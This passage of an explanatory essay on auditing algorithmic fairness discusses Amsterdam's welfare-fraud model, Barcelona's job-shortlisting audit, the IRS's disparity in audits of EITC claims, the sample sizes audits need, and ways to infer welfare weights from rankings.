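The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its own caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found that their mistakes showed the opposite bias.

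In the training files, the developers then gave more weight to Western applicants labelled "investigation-worthy" and to non-Western applicants without that label, and less weight to the other two combinations. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The repair widened disparities that the city's measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already received more wrong flags than other applicants, and that gap grew too. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

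Before the pilot, the city described the system in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The city wrote that the model treated groups "more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The entry now marks the system as out of use but still contains both claims.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, though it started in April according to the city's own pages. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

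| | Who received more wrong flags, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in testing | Almost equal | Men still |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The system also missed its other aims. Investigations rose, and according to Lighthouse Reports the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed. In the city's more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and that the number of false positives fell, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. These accounts conflict, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives, or people investigated needlessly. The city may have meant the proportion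 of false positives, which it had aimed to reduce and which could fall slightly even as the number rose.

The sources also disagree about whether the manual process continued during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced it, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model beat the old method relied on a comparison with an earlier period.

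In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why did the bias reverse?

One suspect is the base rate, which was over 50% in the training files, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model's scores reflect the base rate in its training data. If people with and without errors look the same in both populations, an analyst can correct a score by using odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

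**corrected odds = score odds × (live base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)**

The model's cut-off score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27. The training base rate of 50% gives odds of 1, and the live base rate of 7% gives odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075, so the corrected odds at the cut-off are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096. An application flagged at the cut-off would therefore have had about a 9% chance that it should have been flagged. For an even chance, it would have needed a score of about 0.93.

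This supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the cut-off was too low, though the mismatch was probably smaller than these figures suggest. For Dutch applicants, the original model's true and false positive rates were 44% and 26%. If 7% of applicants had real problems, a model with those rates would flag 27% of applicants, and 89% of its flags would be wrong. Caseworkers' investigations found nothing a little more than half the time, so if the pilot's success rate was close to theirs, its flags were wrong much less often than 89% of the time. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and the share of applications with real problems may well have been higher.

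A lower base rate explains the extra investigations, but it would have pushed the nationality gap in the opposite direction from the one the city saw. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of people who should not be flagged, so, like the flag rate, it changes with a group's base rate. At the original model's implied base rates of 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, equal false positive shares of 13.7% would have meant false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. If both base rates had fallen to 7% and the error rates had stayed the same, the shares would have risen to 24% and 32%. With the Dutch base rate at 7%, a change in base rates alone would have put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage only if the non-Dutch base rate had been above 29%.

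The low cut-off might have contributed to the reversal, since the gap between two groups can change as the cut-off moves. The city can check this using only the flagged cases, by raising the cut-off in steps and recounting the wrong flags in each group. This requires each case's score, and outsiders have only the totals at a single cut-off.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women is 18.3%, or 146 wrongly flagged women compared with 120 men. The gap is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 7. Under these assumptions, a model with no bias against women could have produced the result by chance. Lighthouse Reports has published the real counts, which can replace the assumed ones. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) illustrates the general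 problem with an experiment that drew 1,000 people at random from a dataset of home-equity loans, trained a model on them and measured its fairness. Over 10,000 repetitions, the fairness figures varied widely.

Sampling error also affects the first test, so part of the gap the city repaired may have been noise. If the developers adjusted the weights until the gap in the 2021–22 applications disappeared, those applications were no longer an independent test of the repair.

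Reviewers may also have applied a different standard in the pilot. The labels were open to interpretation, and a reviewer's verdict had consequences in the pilot but not in the first test. If staff became more willing to clear women and Dutch applicants when their verdicts had consequences, the same flags would have been judged wrong more often for those groups. The old manual process, where verdicts also had consequences, showed the same pattern as the pilot, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The city could test it by asking a second team to judge the files with names and nationalities removed.

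Finally, the applicants may have changed, because the pilot began more than a year after the last application in the first test. The city gave Lighthouse Reports confusion matrices for the original and the reweighted model on the training, first-test and pilot data. If the original model still made more mistakes about non-Dutch applicants than about Dutch ones in the pilot, the reweighting had probably overcorrected. If the original model, like the reweighted one, now made more mistakes about Dutch applicants, then either the applicants or the reviewers had changed.

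The available data can therefore show whether the cut-off was too low and how much chance may have contributed. They can partly indicate whether the reweighting was at fault. They can't distinguish a change in applicants from a change in how staff judged them. People would have to reread the files to do that.

### What outsiders could check

European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this was the first arrangement of its kind. It could become a useful model for outside scrutiny of public systems, but it requires trusting the officials, who could have returned wrong or invented figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that they had, and its results largely agreed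 with the city's unpublished reports.

Reproducing the figures was a bigger difficulty. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate its original split of the files into training and test sets. The new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were substantively the same. The city was therefore comparing the pilot with a baseline it could no longer reproduce exactly.

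### Five years of shortlists in Barcelona

Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months, but an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, covers five years. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analyses about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Its author heads Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit, and its recommendation of continuous evaluation supported by independent providers would create work for such firms.

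The audit follows a vacancy through seven stages. An employer sends the vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into keywords and filters. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a set of profiles. The analyst then chooses a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to interview and hire.

The process looks fair if we compare only who registered with who was hired. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures mean a woman was about 93% as likely as a man to be hired. The difference between women and men was larger in the share who reached a shortlist.

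| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, though EU law has no such threshold. Women did about as well as men in low-paid and part-time work, but clearly worse in mid-salary and full-time work. The gap also varied with age and was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have filtered them out, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the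 data.

The gap between men and women also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same years, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if women's relative chances had stayed the same. But if the overall rate was midway between the men's and women's rates in both years, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, moving the agency from below the American threshold to above it. Nobody recorded a deliberate change that would explain this improvement. Because the ratios in the table pool all five years, they may not describe how the agency treated women in 2022.

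The audit shows where the gaps appeared but not what caused them. The data contain nothing about skills or experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. That seems too strong, since an analyst may consider the hours a candidate says she can work. The platform let analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency did not record which filters they used. Neither the agency nor the auditors could see TalentClue's matching logic, so they couldn't compare what the software did with what the analysts did.

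### What officials do with a score

A system's flags affect people only after officials respond to them. In the Amsterdam pilot, one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and an employee in a different department made the final decision. Staff decisions can turn equal flag rates into unequal investigation rates. If a system flags 25% of both group A and group B, but staff drop half of the flags in A and only a fifth of those in B, they will investigate 12.5% of A and 20% of B.

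Courts provide some evidence of how often officials follow an algorithm's advice. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one experiment followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. The review also cites work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing, in which the defendant's age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, so forcing every judge to comply would make some decisions worse. People in laboratory studies respond less to advice. In one study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, which is a reason to study officials at work.

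*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a predictive score at a US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers had only minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would remove the child to foster care within two years. They used the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

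Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, even though the agency investigated the same share of families as before and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Judging by the notes of their discussions, the workers spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on what had recently changed. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates similar to those for other low-scoring children. The researchers advise caution about that result because only 4% of the sample was Black.

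Comparing the scores with later foster care placements would have missed most of this, because the benefit came from what the workers did with the score and showed up in hospital records, which were not part of the prediction target. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. This evidence is weaker because the agency couldn't legally let an algorithm decide alone, so the researchers had to simulate that case. The trial also belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan.

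Office procedures can matter even when staff have little discretion. In 2020 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, stopped using an interview to rank homeless people and began using a score based on county records. The score combined predicted risks of jail, psychiatric hospital stays and frequent emergency visits. Before launch, the auditing firm Eticas found that the models behind the score worked consistently across racial groups.

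*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined who received places in a housing programme after staff began using a new assessment tool. Black and white clients had similar scores, and among people assessed only with the new tool, the study found no evidence of a racial gap in who received a place. Across all clients, both Black and white people received more places than before, and the gap between them did not shrink.

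A fallback interview explained much of the result. The county had too few records on some clients, so staff gave them a short interview that produced a second score, and the higher score counted. Someone with a 5 from the records and an 8 from the interview was listed as an 8, so the interview could raise a score but not lower it. White clients were about twice as likely to have an interview, largely because the county's records on them were poorer. Among the people interviewed, white clients were also much more likely to receive a place, partly because of differences in eligibility such as veteran status and long-term homelessness. Vaithianathan, who helped develop the tool, co-wrote the study, which makes the unfavourable result more credible. The result of the pre-launch review did not carry over to the allocation of housing, though Cheng and colleagues do not show that the review was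 wrong about the models.

### What to measure again after launch

An authority has to repeat different measurements at different points to know whether its test results still hold. Some require only good records, while others require staff to investigate people the system did not flag.

| Stage | What to compare between groups | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Applications arrive | Group sizes and features, against the test files | Records of applicants' groups |
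| The system scores them | Flag rates at the cut-off in use and at others | Saved scores |
| Staff respond | Flags dropped, unflagged cases added, use of any fallback | A log with reasons |
| Investigations end | False positive shares and false discovery rates | Findings on everyone flagged |
| Investigations end | Base rates and false positive rates | Findings on a random sample of unflagged people as well |
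| Later | Payments, housing or harm | Data from outside the system |

The third row is easy to neglect because it concerns staff rather than software. If officials investigate only some of the flagged cases, the fourth row is affected too, because the cases they drop have no findings.

Some of this can start before anyone faces consequences. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* describes a method that estimates each group's new base rate from incoming, unlabelled cases, corrects the scores and chooses new cut-offs to equalise flag rates. Amsterdam might have used the first two steps to find that 0.56 was too low. The method assumes that people with and without errors look the same as they did in the training files, and the authority still needs investigations to check this.

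The authority needs to keep a copy of the original model, the exact test files and the code that produced the published results. Running the original and repaired models on the same live cases helps separate the effect of the repair from the effect of a change in the applicants. The authority should also keep deciding a random share of cases manually, because otherwise it can't tell whether the system is doing better than the staff it replaced.

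A pilot has to include enough people to detect a difference between groups. If the true rates of wrong flags were 15% for men and 18.3% for women, as in the earlier example, a study would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of Amsterdam's pilot, that would take between seven months and a year, and longer for smaller groups such as the migrant women de Zwart worried about. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. On these figures that was reasonable, but with a live system it would have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might discriminate against them. Testing without consequences, as the city did at first, avoids that harm but cannot show how staff behave when their decisions count.

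Wrong flags continued after Amsterdam stopped the pilot and went back to its caseworkers. The city had already found in its own analysis that caseworkers' decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

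## What can a fairness audit establish?

Amsterdam stopped its pilot without knowing whether the model really treated women worse than men, partly because it had too few cases to tell. A fairness audit can settle such a question only if the auditor plans for it before collecting results.

### Planning an audit

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether its system exposes women and men equally to needless investigations. The auditor has to choose:

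- the population, such as everyone who applied in 2026
- the groups to compare, here women and men
- the measure, here the false positive share
- the tolerance, meaning the largest gap the office will accept, say 2 percentage points
- the sample of cases to check
- how to express uncertainty, for example with a 95% confidence interval

An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that the system passes. The choice of population alone can change the result. In US tax data, Elzayn and colleagues' lower estimate of the gap in tax audit rates between Black taxpayers and others was 0.8 percentage points for all taxpayers, 2.0 points among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and 0.1 points among everyone else.

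Auditors often compare a single figure with a fixed tolerance, such as the 0.80 ratio in American employment guidelines. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000, although chance can easily produce a large gap when the group is small.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of men and 12% of women, and the auditor checks n people of each sex. Chance will make the observed gap differ from the true gap of 2 points. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

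**√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ n) = √(0.1956 ÷ n)**

By convention, auditors report a gap only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time between equal groups, so the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Auditors also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), which requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. For a true gap of 0.02, solving 0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.1956 ÷ n) gives about 3,800 people per group.

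| True false positive shares | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

With 800 women and 800 men, Amsterdam's pilot would have had about a 25% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12%. Checking 3,800 of each at the same pace would have taken between 14 months and two years, depending on which account of the pilot's length is right. If the group of interest made up a tenth of applicants, the audit would need about 2,300 people from that group and 20,000 others, which would take three and a half to six years. By then, both the applicants and the software would probably have changed.

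An audit that finds no significant gap does not show that the groups are equal. If the pilot had wrongly flagged exactly 11% of women and 11% of men, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would still have run from about −3 to +3 percentage points. To show that a gap is within its tolerance, an office needs the whole interval to lie inside that tolerance. With 3,800 people per group and equal observed shares, the interval would shrink to about 1.4 points either way, narrow enough for a tolerance of 2 points.

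These figures apply to the false positive share. An audit of false positive rates needs a similar number of people who should not be flagged, so its total sample must be larger.

### Groups too small to test

Few real datasets are large enough for this kind of comparison. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports that detecting a 5-point gap in an error rate requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. That is far more than the table suggests, probably because this error rate counts only patients who have the condition. All 78 patient groups in the paper's benchmark were too small. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

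Ferrara and colleagues calculate how extreme the results for a small group must be before an auditor can report discrimination. If a system refuses 30% of all applicants, it must refuse at least 6 people in a group of 10. If it refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90%, a group of fewer than 35 people can't provide enough evidence even if the system refuses all of them, because it would refuse everyone in a random set of 35 applicants about 2.5% of the time.

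For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test. It starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and draws thousands of plausible values for the gap. The auditor reports a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero. This range reflects the uncertainty for a group of any size, but for a very small group it is so wide that it rules out few possible gaps.

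*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment with a planted gap of 15 percentage points. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved and looking at evidence about the procedure: how it works, which features it uses, how a protected trait could influence the outcome, and what staff have written about their practice.

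### Checking every combination of characteristics

A system can treat large groups equally and still mistreat smaller groups within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided evenly by race and sex, in which a system flags every Black man and every white woman but no one else. An audit that checks race and sex separately would find no disparity, because the system flags half of each race and half of each sex.

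An auditor who tests every combination of d protected traits has 2^d groups to test, so 18 traits give more than 262,000 groups. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about 13,000 false alarms even if the system were perfectly fair.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. If the 5% significance threshold is divided among all 262,000 tests, detecting a gap between 10% and 12% takes about 18,000 people per group instead of 3,800. That increase is modest for so many tests, but few combinations of traits have 18,000 members in any public body's records.

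Kearns and colleagues keep the data requirement manageable by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1% of the population then counts the same as a 1-point gap for half of it. Ferrara and colleagues cite Gohar and Cheng's objection that this weighting may not adequately protect small groups, even from severe unfairness.

Searching for a mistreated group can also be computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a known machine learning problem, that of finding a simple rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected traits alone. For example, if "female, over 50 and born abroad" helps predict who receives a flag, the system flags those women unusually often. This learning problem is hard in the worst case, even for very simple kinds of rule, so there is probably no fast method that always finds a mistreated group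 when one exists.

Ordinary learning programs can often find groups that a decision system mistreats. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to search for mistreated groups defined by 18 traits in a crime dataset, and to train models that treated such groups more equally. If a search finds a mistreated group, the auditor can confirm the result on cases the search did not use. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no group is mistreated, because a better search might have found one.

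*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that it can be hard to determine even whether a mistreated group exists, let alone which group it is. The paper also gives conditions under which a search that finds no such group guarantees fairness. The data must first pass tests showing that they follow a sufficiently regular pattern, and administrative records full of categories and missing entries may well fail those tests.

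### A missing characteristic

Fairness auditors often lack data on the characteristic they want to compare. Elzayn and colleagues had records of about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 tax audits, but the records did not include race.

They calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G), using census data and mortgage applications. With B for being Black, Bayes' rule gives

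**P(B | F, S, G) ∝ P(B) × P(F | B) × P(S | B) × P(G | B)**

The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, but the probabilities were reasonably accurate when the researchers checked them against people's own answers.

Even accurate probabilities of race can produce a wrong estimate of the gap in audit rates, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the gap in two ways. Their weighted estimate counts someone with a 60% probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black taxpayer and 0.4 of a non-Black one. Suppose 100 taxpayers each have a 50% probability of being Black, and 50 of them are Black. If the IRS audits four of the Black taxpayers and one of the others, the true audit rates are 8% and 2%, but the weighted estimate assigns 2.5 audits to each group and shows no gap.

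Their regression estimate instead fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and takes the slope as the gap. This exaggerates the gap if people with a higher probability face more tax audits than others of the same race, perhaps because they live in poorer neighbourhoods.

Let D be the true gap, and let b be a taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black. Y is 1 if the IRS audited the return, and B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black. In a large sample,

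**weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)**

**regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)**

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers found that both were positive among about 2.5 million taxpayers whose records matched North Carolina's voter register, where many voters state their race.

The weighted estimate of the IRS audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The regression estimate gave a ratio of 4.7. Both ratios are far above 1, so the main finding holds despite the uncertainty about individuals' race. Another authority that lacks data on ethnicity could use the same method, provided it knows the true ethnicity of a reasonably representative part of its population.

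### From a gap to its cause

Many audits end once they have measured a gap. Elzayn and colleagues went on to test several explanations for it.

EITC claimants of all races face more tax audits than most people, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. In the researchers' main calculation, this higher claim rate explained about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates, while about 70% came from differences in audit rates between Black claimants and other claimants. Other methods give different shares, but differences among claimants remain important in all of them. Officials' prejudice against individuals was an unlikely cause, because the IRS selects most of these returns automatically and without information on race.

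Black claimants might also have underreported more tax. Ordinary tax audits can't settle this because of selective labels. Each year, however, the IRS also picks some 13,500 to 15,500 taxpayers at random and checks their returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues combined 71,878 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014. They could then work out how often the IRS audited people of a given race who had underreported a given amount:

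**P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) ÷ P(amount | race)**

The denominator describes all claimants of that race, so only the random audits can supply it. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

The researchers then treated the claimants in the random sample as a population whose true errors they knew. They simulated different rules for choosing 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate.

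| Rule for choosing EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rules that looked only for overclaimed credits selected Black claimants at least about twice as often as others, while those that looked for all underreported tax selected them less than half as often. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims came close to reproducing the IRS's actual selection, and government documents describe its main programme for choosing EITC returns as a search for ineligible credit claims. Together, these findings are strong evidence that much of the gap in selection rates came from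 a policy decision about what to look for. Prediction errors apparently widened the gap, which was 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaims and 1.75 with predictions.

The rules differ because they find different mistakes. Among returns selected with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, 80% claimed a child who did not qualify. Among those selected with perfect knowledge of all underreported tax, 86% underreported business income. An estimated 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others claimed a child wrongly. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates among Black claimants contribute to this difference, because people generally can't claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The claimants who underreported the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

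Pursuing all underreported tax at the same audit rate would raise total costs nearly tenfold, because the share of audits involving claimants with a substantial business would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these claimants cost the IRS $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. The additional underreporting found would still substantially exceed the additional cost. The simulations leave out other aims a tax authority may have, such as deterring cheating.

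### What the IRS has done since

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the response. The division that handles most EITC cases started 86,521 tax audits of EITC claims in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 a year earlier, and moved staff to other work. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine-learning pilots. One would look for ineligible credit claims. The other, which began in August 2024, examines claimants' business expenses to test the findings of Elzayn and colleagues.

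Fewer tax audits can narrow a gap measured in percentage points without making the selection fairer. If the IRS had cut audits by the same proportion for both groups, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to about 1.4% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.5% for others. Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others. The IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparity, and TIGTA warned that without one the IRS could not tell whether its efforts had made a difference. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audit selections every year.

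The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found a problem with how the IRS labels the results of tax audits. The IRS wants few audits to end with no change to the taxpayer's bill. But if a taxpayer does not answer its letters, it generally disallows the claim and counts the case as a change. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, so it may be selecting the kinds of people who do not reply instead of those who owe tax. GAO also found that some of the system's risk scores date from 2001 and vary by sex. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but by October 2025 GAO had not confirmed any action on them.

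Outsiders have had trouble checking the new scoring model. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) calls the changes promising but says the subcommittee could not assess them thoroughly. The IRS has also lost people who could do such work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research group that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

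The pressure to pursue overclaimed credits has grown. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that IRS audits still fell mostly on the richest and poorest taxpayers in September 2026. The IRS does not appear to have published figures showing whether the racial gap has narrowed.

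### What auditors need to see

Elzayn and colleagues had unusually good access. Their team included an IRS employee and a Treasury employee, and it could draw on individual tax returns, random audits, and nearly all the training data and features used to select EITC returns. Outside auditors usually see much less, which limits what they can find.

Some auditors can only submit invented cases and read the scores. They can test whether the system uses sex directly by changing only an applicant's sex. A similar test for race would have found nothing at the IRS, because race is not an input. Invented cases also can't show how often a system is wrong, because they have no true answer to compare with the score.

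An auditor who has the model can see which features it uses, measure how much each affects the score, and run the model on any set of cases. This makes proxies easier to find. However, a model that predicts overclaimed credits well would look sound in such an inspection, even if overclaimed credits were the wrong target.

An auditor with data on real decisions can measure gaps even when the model is secret. The method of Kearns and colleagues, for example, needs only people's protected traits, the system's decisions and the true answers. To find out why a gap exists, an auditor also needs the training data and documents explaining the system's purpose. In the IRS study, the researchers combined all of these with random audits, and their case that the system's target caused the gap would have been much weaker if any one had been missing.

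A system may also be presented to auditors in a form unlike the one in use.

### Proofs and certificates

Cryptographic records can help link an audit to the system that made a decision. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such records for agencies that use large language models to help score research proposals. The agency would run the model in a protected area of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter. For each proposal, the processor would sign a record that identifies:

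- the applicant's original file
- the text that the model received
- the version of the model and its scoring rules
- the resulting score

An appeals board could use the record to confirm that the agency had used the model it declared and that nobody had later altered the score. The board would not have to see the model, but it would have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Bicakci makes clear that the record does not prove that an evaluation is fair or correct, and a biased model would still receive a valid record.

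A zero-knowledge proof lets a model's owner convince others that a calculation of the model's fairness is correct without revealing the model. The system in *FairZK* (2025) produced such a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It calculates a fairness measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular dataset. Part of the calculation finds the most that each layer of the model can enlarge a difference between two inputs, which helps set an upper limit on how far apart two groups' scores can be. Bicakci thinks zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for large language models with tens of billions of parameters.

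Such a proof guarantees that the model meets a specific mathematical condition, given the stated information about its inputs. If that information describes last year's applicants and this year's are different, the proof may no longer apply. A retrained model needs a new proof. The IRS could in principle have proved that its model predicted overclaimed credits equally well for every group and still have audited Black claimants more often. Much of that gap came from the policy decision to look for overclaimed credits, which a correct proof about the model's predictions would not address.

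### Which of the three questions an audit answers

An authority can audit old files to test whether its system meets the chosen fairness measure, within a margin of error that depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. To find out whether the system still meets the measure on live cases, the authority has to audit those cases repeatedly and investigate people the system did not select. The IRS's annual random audits are a good model for this, though they are expensive.

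A fairness audit cannot decide whether the measure expresses the value the authority intended, but its findings can be important evidence. IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of a tax audit, regardless of demographic characteristics. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants faced a higher risk than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. They also found a gap among claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts of credits, so the IRS fell short of its officials' principle under either definition of noncompliance.

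The principle does not determine which kind of noncompliance the IRS should pursue, but the study shows whom each choice would burden and roughly what it would cost. According to the study, Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits first, so the agency could choose differently.

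## Can the values a system serves be read back from its decisions?

An authority reveals something about its values whenever it puts one person ahead of another, even if it has never stated those values precisely. Economists have long applied this idea to taxes. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), Christiansen showed in 1977 how to work back from a government's tax policy to the welfare weights that would justify it. A welfare weight is how much a policy counts a benefit to one person relative to the same benefit to another.

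*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) extended the approach to any programme that ranks people. The paper applied it to PROGRESA, which began paying cash to poor Mexican households in 1997, and concluded that the programme's ranking gave indigenous households a lower welfare weight than others, even though it favoured them for selection. The published version, *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), is more cautious about that result.

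### Favoured, or helped more?

If a programme serves poor households before richer ones, its designers may care more about the poor, or they may care about everyone equally and think the money helps the poor more. They may even care more about the rich, but think the money helps the poor so much more that the poor should still come first. The order fits all three explanations, so an analyst also needs to know how much each household gains.

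A ranking that looks neutral can imply a preference between groups. If two groups have equal priority but one gains twice as much from each payment, the ranking gives each unit of benefit to that group half the weight of a unit of benefit to the other.

### From a ranking to weights

The analyst first estimates how much each household gains from the programme, ideally from a randomised trial. The estimate has to vary with characteristics such as income and the ages of the children.

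The next step is to write the value of serving household i as a weight multiplied by a gain:

**ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (Σⱼ bⱼΔvᵢⱼ + a)**

- ΔSᵢ is the total value of serving household i, as the policy counts it.
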